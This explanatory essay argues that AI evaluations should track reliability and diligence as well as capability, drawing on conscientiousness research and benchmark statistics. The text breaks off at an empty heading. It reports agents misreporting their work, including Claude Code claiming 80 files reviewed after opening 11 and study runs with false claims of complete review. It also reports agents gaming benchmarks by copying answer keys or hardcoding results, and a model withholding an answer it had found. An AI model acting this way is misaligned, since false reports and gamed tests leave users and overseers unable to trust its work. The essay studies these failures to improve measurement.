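# Should AI capability measures track reliability and diligence as well as intelligence?

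## What is the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably?

Developers of artificial intelligence compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The result is usually the percentage of tasks that a system solved. This is good evidence of what the system can do, but weaker evidence of whether its work is consistent from one day to the next and whether the tasks it reports as finished really are. An employer would want to know both things about a new member of staff, and some researchers now want AI evaluations to cover them too.

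A case from July 2026 shows that an AI system can be able to do a task without doing it dependably. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a story that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune magazine. A user gave 80 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and told it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report. The user looked more closely and found that Claude Code had opened only 11.

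Nolan does not name the user, and the story reached print through Russell, so it is an anecdote that illustrates a kind of failure but does not show how common the failure is. Still, it raises three questions that a single success rate does not separate: whether the system can do the task, whether it does so every time, and whether it does the whole job and reports truthfully on it. Nothing in the story suggests that the task was beyond Claude Code. A program that can open 11 files can open 80, though it may not be able to review 80 well. One run cannot establish what the tool would do on the next. The story does establish that Claude Code left 69 files unopened and covered them in its report anyway.

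In a controlled test reported in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models review jobs of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service and the vetting of a collection of mathematical proofs. They then searched the log of every run to see which files' contents had reached the model, counting a file as opened if even one distinctive line had. The material for each job fitted within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so lack of room cannot explain a skipped file. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review in its final report or failed to mention the gap. These rates are not estimates for agent work in general. They come from only five jobs, which Smyth and colleagues made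 demanding partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Three runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same job are more instructive than the averages. The model had to review 100 configuration files for a cloud computing system, one of which contained a disabled fraud alarm.

- In one run the model opened 78 files, stated that it had read all of them, and missed the alarm, whose file it had never opened.
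- In another it opened 85 files, and its report distinguished the groups it had read in full from those it had only searched. It opened the alarm's file but overlooked the fault.
- In another it opened all 100, with help from a subagent (a second agent to which it handed part of the reading), and found the alarm.

The complete run shows that the model could do the job, and the other two show that it would not always do so. The 78-file and 85-file runs differ more in the honesty of their reports than in the amount of work done. A reader would know where to look again from the 85-file report but would have no reason to look after reading the 78-file one. Smyth and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. In the full tally of 100 runs across all five jobs, Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47, disclosed a gap in 13, left a gap unmentioned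 in 1 and falsely claimed a full review in 39.

The models seem to have missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the necessary evidence, rather than because they lacked skill. Across all the models, when a model had received every line needed to identify a planted defect, it named the defect in its report 83.2% of the time. When any of those lines was missing, it did so 1.8% of the time.

### The terms

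An AI agent here means a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a file system or a code editor. The term was once much broader, and Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* gives a thermostat as an example. Many researchers now treat being "agentic" as a matter of degree.

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools and manages its loop of actions. Claude Code is a scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, explains that anyone evaluating an agent is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A fault in the scaffold can make an agent less dependable. For example, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools, and Anthropic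 traced the complaints to a bug in how the software handled the model's record of its earlier reasoning. The software kept discarding that record, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices.

Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, with the instructions, tools and time it needs to perform at its best. One success in ten attempts may be enough to establish it. The common headline figure, pass@1, is the chance that a system succeeds at a task on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks in the benchmark. It reflects both capability and reliability, because it falls when a system cannot do some of the tasks and also when it can do them all but only some of the time.

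Suppose two agents each score 60% on ten tasks. One solves the same six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task. Their pass@1 is identical, but only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and judge the first agent far more manageable.

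The two agents differ in reliability, which is how dependably a system performs across repeated attempts, small changes in conditions and time. Consistency is the part of reliability that concerns repeating the same task under the same conditions. Researchers have measures for it, such as pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an inconsistent airline customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Small changes in conditions can also cause errors. For example, an agent might book the right flight for a traveller who writes "Friday morning" but the wrong date for one who writes "Friday AM". Performance can also change over time because companies update their databases and tools, so an agent that worked last month may misread a date in a new format.

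Standards bodies define reliability similarly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A document from the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes a shorter definition from another international standard: "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Sources disagree about whether reliability includes robustness, the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances. NIST lists robustness as a separate but related property, while Rabanser and colleagues include it in reliability, along with predictability (whether a system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

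Engineers who build aircraft or reactors define reliability as the probability that a system will run without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a forecast of the demands on the system, and limits on its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents do not yet have any of these. When an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, one observer will call it a success and another a failure. The agent may also encounter any web page or instruction, and its environment changes over time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure a set of observable behaviours as a working substitute for the engineers' probability until someone can establish a sound basis for calculating that probability for agents.

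None of the twelve metrics measures how much of the requested work an agent did. That is part of diligence, which means doing all the work requested, including the checks it needs, and reporting truthfully on it. The observable part of diligence is follow-through, or staying with a task to the end. The nearest human trait is conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, hard-working, dependable and careful, which psychologists measure separately from intelligence.

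An agent can be reliable without being diligent, and the reverse is also possible. If it opens only 11 of 80 files on every run and always claims to have opened all 80, it is consistent but not diligent. An agent that works through every file and reports honestly, but reaches a different verdict each time, is diligent but unreliable. The two qualities also require different evidence. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the outcome of an attempt, which is the state in which the agent leaves its environment, from the transcript, which is the complete record of its steps. If an agent says it has booked a flight, a tester can check the airline's database for the reservation. A file review leaves nothing comparable to check. A report that finds nothing wrong may read the same whether the agent opened every file or none, so the tester has to read the transcript.

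Words like "diligent" and "lazy" can mislead by suggesting motives. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Nolan that the apparent laziness of recent models is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended work. This explanation may be right, but diligence can be measured without knowing the cause. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's final report with the record of its actions, without inferring intent.

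### Two meanings of "reliability"

Psychologists use "reliability" to mean the repeatability of a test's scores. A questionnaire is reliable in their sense if the same people get about the same scores when they take it again. This is a property of the measuring instrument, whereas reliability in the engineers' sense is a property of the machine.

Both senses turn up in writing about AI, sometimes within a single project. An early draft of NIST's framework, which RAII quoted in its comments to the agency, treated "statistical reliability" as a matter of noise and measurement bias in data, whereas the 2023 version defines reliability as performing without failure. Smyth and colleagues used the psychologists' sense when they checked their own method. They had used a language model as a judge to sort the reports from 774 incomplete runs into honest and misleading ones. To check how far they could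 trust a single verdict, they had the judge classify each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. They call this "judge reliability", and it doesn't measure how consistently the agents behaved.

A reliable test can therefore show that an agent is unreliable. But if an agent's results vary widely between attempts, its score from a single run of a small benchmark will vary too, so a tester who wants a repeatable score must average over many attempts. Averaging makes the score more stable without making the agent more consistent.

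### The proposal and the main positions

Under the proposal examined here, people who publish capability results for AI systems would also publish how dependably those systems succeed, whether they do all the work, and whether they report it truthfully. Some developers already measure some of this privately. Anthropic advises teams to keep both capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and show what an agent can do at all, and regression tests, which should stay near a 100% pass rate and show whether the agent can still do what it used to.

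Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately, alongside accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study, that, broadly, accuracy is about how often a system fails and reliability is about the nature of those failures. The study's metrics leave out the amount of work done, so the case for measuring diligence has to draw on other evidence, such as the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues.

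Rabanser and colleagues raise and reject an objection to their own work, that a separate measure of reliability is redundant because reliability will follow from rising capability. On this view, an agent that succeeds at everything is consistent by definition, so developers can keep raising success rates and expect erratic behaviour to shrink as they do.

Others may think reliability matters only for some decisions. An erratic coding assistant wastes some time if a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but when an agent issues refunds unattended, its errors reach customers. For brainstorming, a tool that produces the same ideas on every run is not much use. Rabanser and colleagues accept a version of this view, since they want the required level of reliability to rise with an agent's autonomy. Their opponents could also agree that reliability is essential for unattended agents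 and still expect more capable models to supply it.

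## In people, does conscientiousness predict results beyond intelligence?

Conscientious people tend to do better at work and at school than less conscientious people of the same intelligence, although the difference is modest. Psychologists have gathered data on this for over a century. An employer who knows how intelligent each applicant is can therefore still learn something from how careful and hard-working they are. In people, then, it is wrong to assume that reliability simply follows from capability. These data cannot settle whether the same is true of AI systems, but they do show how to test for it.

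Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two quantities have no linear relationship. Psychologists who study hiring call the correlation between a test score and job performance the test's validity. They usually estimate it with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

### How psychologists measure conscientiousness

Researchers usually measure conscientiousness with a questionnaire in which people describe themselves. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "conscientiousness"?*, asked 477 people to rate statements such as "I begin tasks right away." Agreeing with "I find it hard to get down to work" lowered a person's score. Some questionnaires are much longer. *Conscientiousness and fruit and vegetable consumption* used one with 60 statements, which 2,136 Americans answered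 on a four-point scale.

Conscientiousness is one of the "Big Five", the broad traits into which many psychologists divide personality. Its narrower components, called facets, include industriousness (working hard and getting started promptly), orderliness (keeping things organised) and dependability (meeting one's obligations). Industriousness and dependability are closer than orderliness to what diligence means for an AI agent, since an organised person can still leave work unfinished.

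Researchers do not agree on a list of facets. The diet study included traditionalism and virtue, while Erceg and colleagues measured perfectionism. Older research varied even more, and Hurtz and Donovan (2000), in *Personality and Job Performance*, complained that much of the data in earlier meta-analyses did not come from Big Five questionnaires. An average over many studies therefore combines measures of somewhat different things.

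Researchers can also ask other people to rate someone's self-discipline. *Self-Discipline Outdoes IQ in Predicting Academic Performance of Adolescents* (Duckworth and Seligman, 2005) combined schoolchildren's own answers with ratings from their parents and teachers. It also tested the children's behaviour directly by offering them a choice between one dollar now and two dollars later.

### Performance at work

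From the mid-1960s until about 1990, most personnel psychologists doubted that personality tests were much use in hiring. Barrick and Mount (1991), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, helped change their minds. They pooled studies of professionals, police officers, managers, sales staff, and skilled and semi-skilled workers, and looked at job performance, training performance, and personnel records. Of the five traits, only conscientiousness was consistently related to all three measures in every group. Extraversion, by contrast, predicted performance in management and sales, where the work involves dealing with people.

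Later and larger reviews confirmed that the relation is widespread. *A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) combined 92 meta-analyses covering more than 1.1 million people and found that conscientiousness had a desirable relation to 98% of the 175 variables examined. But the relation is usually weak. *Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2021) drew on 54 meta-analyses and put the correlation at 0.20 for job performance and 0.28 for academic performance.

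None of these figures shows how much conscientiousness adds for an employer who already has intelligence scores. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) calculated how much each of 18 other selection methods improved the prediction of job performance when added to an intelligence test. Intelligence alone had a validity of 0.51, a figure from a US Department of Labor study of more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs. Conscientiousness alone had a validity of 0.31. Together they reached 0.60, an 18% improvement over intelligence alone. Adding years of education instead raised the figure only to 0.52.

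Psychologists have since revised the 1998 figures downwards because of how they were adjusted for a problem called range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores on a test, its staff will all have similar scores. The scores will then do little to predict which of them work best, even though the test may have been very useful for screening out weak applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards to estimate how well the test would work among everyone who applied.

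Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why this adjustment was usually too large. Researchers had calculated it from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. They then applied it to every study, although about 80% of the studies had tested people who already held the job. Employers had rarely chosen those people by the test in question, so their scores usually varied nearly as widely as applicants' scores. With more cautious adjustments, the validity of intelligence falls from 0.51 to 0.31 and that of conscientiousness from 0.31 to 0.21.

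In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the advice against adjusting studies of current employees for range restriction, and identify conditions in which it does distort such studies. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider the conditions implausible for the typical study, because the employer would have had to hire no more than about one applicant in ten, using a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test. Other critics object that the revised average for intelligence does not account for job complexity. This concern is reasonable, because Schmidt and Hunter reported validities from 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones.

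Newer data give an even lower figure for intelligence. Sackett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Griebe and others of 113 studies from this century, which found a corrected validity of 0.23. Griebe's team suspect the figure is lower because the economy has changed. Manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, whereas employers now also judge people on teamwork and other things that depend less on intelligence.

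### What a second measure adds

A second test helps an employer only if it provides information that the first did not. Measuring applicants' height in inches adds nothing to measuring it in centimetres, no matter how well height predicts success at basketball. The key figure is therefore the correlation between the two tests.

Conscientiousness and intelligence are almost uncorrelated, so an employer can infer almost nothing about how conscientious someone is from how intelligent they are. A 2022 meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues, covering 272 studies and 162,636 people, found a correlation of −0.02. Erceg and colleagues, who summarise this work, report that no facet of conscientiousness had a correlation with intelligence above 0.05 in size. In their own sample, the correlation for the whole trait was −0.04. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023), another meta-analysis,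 found statistically significant relations for two facets, order and achievement striving, but even a weak relation can be significant in a large body of data.

The amount that the second test adds is called its incremental validity, and a short formula gives it. Let a be the correlation between intelligence and performance, b the correlation between conscientiousness and performance, and r the correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness. R is the correlation between performance and the best weighted combination of the two scores:

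R² = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²)

R² is the share of the variation in performance that the two scores account for together. The same formula can be rearranged to separate the contribution of each:

R² = a² + (b − ar)² / (1 − r²)

The first term, a², is what intelligence accounts for by itself, and the rest is what conscientiousness adds. If conscientiousness were related to performance only because intelligent people were more conscientious, its correlation with performance would be ar. Subtracting ar from b therefore leaves what conscientiousness contributes on its own.

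With the revised validities, a is 0.31 and b is 0.21. If we take r as 0, R² is 0.0961 + 0.0441, or about 0.14, so adding a conscientiousness test raises the validity, R, from 0.31 to 0.37. If the two traits correlated at 0.5, the test would raise it only to 0.32. At a correlation of about 0.68, the test would add nothing, even though conscientiousness would still predict performance on its own.

When r is 0, the second term of the rearranged formula is b². Conscientiousness then accounts for an additional 4.4% of the variation in performance however well intelligence predicts performance, so the dispute over intelligence tests does not affect this figure. The table shows how the gain in validity changes with different estimates, with r set to 0 throughout.

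| Estimates | Intelligence alone | Conscientiousness alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 figures | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Revised figures | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Revised, with this century's figure for intelligence | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Revised, with conscientiousness reduced by 30% for publication bias | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

These gains are small. On the revised figures, intelligence and conscientiousness together leave about 86% of the variation in performance unexplained. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, intelligence scores alone will correctly predict which of two randomly chosen workers does the better work about 60% of the time. Using both scores raises that to about 62%.

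Schmidt and Hunter also give a formula for what such a gain is worth to an employer. It multiplies the gain in validity by the standard deviation of workers' output and by how far above average the successful applicants scored. In skilled work, the standard deviation is about 32% of the average worker's output. For a firm that hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, raising validity from 0.31 to 0.37 therefore means about 1.6% more output per worker. A large firm might pay for a questionnaire to get that, but the improvement is small.

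The gain also depends on what else the employer measures. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for a combination of six methods: intelligence tests, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, integrity tests, situational judgment tests and biodata (scored questions about a person's past). Conscientiousness received a weight of −0.04, close to zero, probably because the other methods, especially integrity tests, already captured the useful information it provides. Removing intelligence tests lowered the validity of the combination only from 0.61 to 0.56. The strongest single predictors were mostly specific to the job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge, and an employer who can watch applicants do some of the actual work has less need of a questionnaire about their character.

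### Performance at school

Conscientiousness correlates somewhat more strongly with academic results than with job performance. Zell and Lesick report a correlation of 0.28 with academic results, which would account for about 8% of the variation. Nearly all of that should be on top of what intelligence explains, because Poropat's 2009 meta-analysis, a standard source on personality and grades, put the correlation between conscientiousness and intelligence at −0.03.

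Duckworth and Seligman make a much bigger claim in the best-known single study. They measured the self-discipline of 140 eighth-grade pupils in the autumn and compared it with their results the following spring, then repeated the study with another 164 pupils and added an IQ test. In the second group, self-discipline accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in final grades as IQ did. The same was true of attendance, selection for a competitive high school, and hours spent on homework. Self-discipline still predicted final grades after the researchers allowed for IQ, achievement-test scores and grades early in the year.

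"More than twice" refers to variation accounted for, which is the square of a correlation, so a factor of two means the correlations differ by a factor of only about 1.4. The ratio also may not generalise. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the pupils attended a magnet school. Such schools often select their pupils, and if this one selected on ability, the narrower range of IQs would have made IQ look less important than it is among children generally. Teachers also supplied some of the self-discipline ratings, and a teacher's opinion of a pupil can influence both the rating and the grade. The attendance result does not have this last problem, and it supports the general finding, though not its exact size.

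The choice of academic result also matters. The outcomes on which self-discipline beat IQ by more than two to one do not include standardised test scores. *IQ and Self Control* (2012) criticises earlier research for treating course grades and standardised test scores as the same thing. Course grades partly reflect whether a pupil regularly hands in homework, whereas a standardised test measures what the pupil can do in one sitting. Similarly, Sackett and colleagues expect intelligence to matter less for typical performance at work over a long period than for maximum performance under observation, because effort varies more on ordinary days.

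### How well the finding holds up

Publication bias makes the relation between conscientiousness and job performance look stronger than it is. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) reanalysed 113 correlations from earlier research. The average was 0.19 in journal articles but only 0.12 in other sources, including unpublished work. They concluded that small effects had often failed to reach the journals and that the usual estimates were about 30% too high. Reducing the revised validity of 0.21 by that proportion gives 0.15, the figure in the last row of the table. This halves the gain from conscientiousness, leaving only a small one.

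Self-report is a weakness, especially in hiring, because applicants have a reason to claim that they start tasks promptly, whether or not they do. More intelligent applicants may also be better at guessing which answers an employer wants, which would make conscientiousness scores correlate with intelligence scores and reduce what the conscientiousness test adds. Of the 113 samples that Kepes and McDaniel analysed, 109 consisted of people already in the job, who had less reason to exaggerate. The four samples of applicants had a higher average correlation with job performance, 0.24 against 0.16, although faking should lower it. Four samples are too few to dismiss the worry, but they don't support the idea that faking makes the tests useless.

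Most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, but a supervisor may give a high rating to someone who merely looks busy, or may see very little of the work. One sample that Kepes and McDaniel singled out as an outlier consisted of state troopers, who usually patrol alone. Other researchers have suggested that tests predict police performance poorly because supervisors have few chances to observe it. Random errors in ratings also weaken the correlation with conscientiousness, so researchers correct for them. Sackett and colleagues assume a rating reliability, in the psychologists' sense, of 0.60. Dividing the average correlation of 0.16 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.21, the same as their revised validity. This correction cannot remove a consistent preference for people who appear diligent.

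The validity of conscientiousness also varies widely between workplaces. In the figures from Sackett and colleagues, it is 0.02 or less in about one setting in ten. Validity is higher when the questions are about behavior at work instead of behavior in general, averaging 0.25 with almost no variation between studies. Combining this measure with intelligence, which has a validity of 0.31, would give a validity of 0.40.

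How well conscientiousness and intelligence predict performance depends partly on the job. Wilmot and Ones found that conscientiousness predicted performance less well in highly complex occupations than in simple or moderately complex ones, while Schmidt and Hunter found that intelligence predicted it best in the most complex jobs. According to *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes*, the University of Minnesota's summary of Wilmot and Ones's work, conscientiousness is most valuable when people pursue conventional goals through persistence in a predictable setting. It may help a clerk checking several hundred forms more than a scientist choosing a research question.

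It is less clear whether a person can be too conscientious. Someone who refuses to stop until everything is perfect might miss deadlines, so the benefits could plausibly level off or reverse at the top of the scale. A correlation cannot show this because it summarises the relation as a straight line. *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups*, a later study by Wilmot and Ones, found that the five personality traits together predicted performance best in moderately complex occupations. This upside-down U compares occupations, so it does not show whether the most conscientious person in an office does better or worse than a slightly less conscientious colleague.

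The evidence that conscientiousness causes better results is weaker than the evidence that it predicts them. *Who does well in life?*, a study of 9,646 American adults, linked conscientiousness to income, wealth and life satisfaction after allowing for cognitive ability and the other Big Five traits. But it measured everyone only once, so it cannot rule out that success makes people more conscientious. *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity*, a small study of German and Swiss workers, also linked conscientiousness to income and job satisfaction, but found no link to the skill level of people's occupations.

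Studies that follow people over time are more informative. Duckworth and Seligman measured self-discipline months before final grades and controlled for earlier grades, which makes it less likely that good grades explain the self-discipline. *Changes in personality traits linked to significant life outcomes* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research in which changes in personality, as well as stable traits, predicted how people's lives went. A stable advantage such as a wealthy upbringing cannot easily explain why changes in personality predict outcomes, although a new job or an illness could alter both a person's traits and their prospects.

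An experiment that made some people more conscientious and compared their results with those of a similar group left alone would be more convincing. Employers don't need that evidence to choose between applicants, because a trait that predicts good work is useful in hiring whether or not it causes the good work. But Deniz Ones also wants societies to invest in school programmes that develop conscientiousness, and these would achieve little if conscientiousness merely accompanied some other advantage that caused the better results.

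## Do AI evaluations measure a model's best performance or its usual performance?

Lee Cronbach, a psychologist who wrote a standard textbook on testing, distinguished tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people can do when they try their hardest, from tests of typical performance, which measure what they usually do. Intelligence tests are the first kind, and conscientiousness questionnaires are the second. Most headline scores for AI systems fall somewhere between the two. They are averages, so they don't show a system's best attempt, but developers often obtain them under better conditions than ordinary users have.

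In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied Cronbach's distinction to job performance. In their account, workers perform at their maximum when they know they are being assessed, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. Everyone's motivation is then high, so differences in performance mostly reflect ability, whereas on ordinary days they also reflect differences in motivation.

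Researchers measured both maximum and typical performance in more than 1,000 supermarket cashiers, some newly hired and some experienced. To measure maximum performance, they asked the cashiers to process a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as possible. To measure typical performance, they used computerised till records of the same cashiers' speed and errors during ordinary shifts. The correlation between a cashier's speed in the test and speed on shift was below 0.2 among the new staff and below 0.4 among the experienced staff, so the test results alone were a poor guide to who was fastest on an ordinary shift.

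Later studies found a similar gap in other jobs. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled them and found a correlation of about 0.4 between the two kinds of performance, which means that one accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, how researchers measured performance, and the study setting. Ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) found that, among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, general mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance. The pooled result is the safer guide because it draws on more studies. Employers who hire on tests of knowledge and skill are therefore using people's best performance to predict their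 everyday work, and Klehe and Latham (2013), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, link this mismatch to the weakness of such predictions.

"Maximum" in this research refers to the conditions of the test, not the highest of several scores. A cashier who has one try at the standard load still gets a maximum-performance score, even if that try goes badly. This distinction matters for AI because a tester can move a model's score towards its best in two separate ways, by counting attempts generously or by improving the conditions in which the model works.

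### How testers count attempts

The usual headline figure, pass@1, is an average. If a model has a chance pᵢ of solving task i, and there are n tasks, its expected pass@1 is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Pass@1 counts every failed attempt in full, and nothing in its formula picks out the model's best attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how consistently models answer easy questions, describes both pass@1 and pass@k as measures of a model's "ceiling", but this is true only of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

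The main problem with an average is that very different patterns of success can produce the same one. The table shows how the two 60% agents that Rabanser and colleagues imagine would score under four ways of counting five attempts, assuming the second agent's attempts are independent.

| What counts as success | Agent that always solves the same six tasks | Agent with a 60% chance on every task |
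|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 60% | 60% |
| A majority of five attempts | 60% | 68% |
| At least one of five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| All five attempts | 60% | 8% |

A standard result in statistics makes the difference exact. The variation in the result of a single attempt at a randomly chosen task has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part comes from differences between tasks and the second from chance within each task. The left-hand side is 0.24 for both agents. For the agent that always solves the same six tasks, all 0.24 comes from the first part, and for the other agent all of it comes from the second. Pass@1 determines only the total. Separating the parts requires at least two attempts per task, however many tasks the benchmark contains. Critics should therefore fault capability benchmarks for publishing an average without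 its spread. Only some benchmarks present peak scores as ordinary ones.

Scores such as pass@k, which count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, measure a model's best performance. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five will solve a task at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, but its user gets that success rate only if someone can always tell a good attempt from the bad ones. A programmer can sometimes do this by running each version of a program against a set of tests, but someone who asks for legal advice ten times and gets ten different answers usually can't tell which one is right.

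Majority voting doesn't require such a judge. The developer runs the model several times and submits the most common answer, which works for a number or a multiple-choice answer but not easily for an essay. A user could also pay for the extra runs, and a voted score can represent ordinary use if voting is built into the product. Voting makes some results worse. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 40% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right only 32% of the time.

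### The conditions of the test

Testers control something similar to a model's effort when they choose its instructions, its tools and how much text it may write while reasoning before it answers. They can also search for the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Testers who look for dangerous abilities have good reason to do this. An office worker who types a request into a chat window does none of it, so an average over carefully elicited attempts is closer to a measure of the model's best performance than of its usual performance.

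The scaffold alone can change a model's score a good deal. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine main models in 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. On some benchmarks, it compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on repairing software, though the general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper to run. A company that buys a general-purpose agent should therefore expect worse performance than the same model achieved with a specialised scaffold.

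No single scaffold gets the best performance from every model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models. Cost can also vary far more than accuracy. On this benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

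More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy at the higher setting was equal or lower in 21. They say that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is slightly too strong because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a result of 21 or more out of 36 would occur about one time in five. The result therefore gives little reason to think that extra reasoning does harm, but it is evidence against assuming that the highest setting always produces a model's best performance. The models date from 2025, and "high" for the Anthropic ones meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Newer models with larger budgets may behave differently.

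A benchmark score can also overstate even a model's best performance, because an agent can score well through shortcuts that wouldn't help a user who needs a new answer. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search agents' logs for shortcuts, violated instructions and other problems, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent found the official answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the automatic tests. One scaffold for a customer service benchmark contained examples taken from the benchmark, so the researchers discarded its results.

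Other faults lowered scores. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The test setup, rather than the agent, probably caused some of those failures. AssistantBench also included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information. A low score in such a case reflects the unhelpful instruction as well as the model's ability. But removing every such obstacle would make the test better at measuring capability and worse at measuring everyday performance, because browsers also crash and instructions are also unclear in ordinary use.

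The logs also recorded working habits that an accuracy score leaves out. Agents that checked their results, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks that are going well. Accuracy scores also leave out how serious a failure is. A web benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. In the customer service tests, some agents booked flights with the wrong card.

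### Errors in the answer key

Old benchmarks on which models score nearly 100% make it hard to tell whether a model is dependable on simple work, because some of the official answers are wrong. If 20 answers out of 1,000 are wrong, a perfect model will score 98%. Another model that scores 97% might then be making about ten real mistakes per thousand questions, which a developer can easily dismiss as more errors in the answer key.

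In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected questions with wrong or ambiguous answers in 15 existing benchmarks, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models of the time still failed some of the simple questions that remained, including elementary maths word problems. Six of the benchmarks increased in difficulty from single arithmetic operations to high-school maths. The researchers defined a model's "reliability frontier" as the hardest of these six on which it scored 100%, the level up to which a user might trust it completely.

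The platinum benchmarks were an early attempt to test whether models avoid failure rather than whether they have a skill, which required clean answers. But each benchmark had only 100 to 274 questions, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of a perfect score on 200 questions, so luck can move the reliability frontier.

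Hard tests also have wrong answers in their answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The Center for AI Safety has since released a corrected version. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page recommends using it once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which errors in the key hide further progress.

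### Humanity's First Exam

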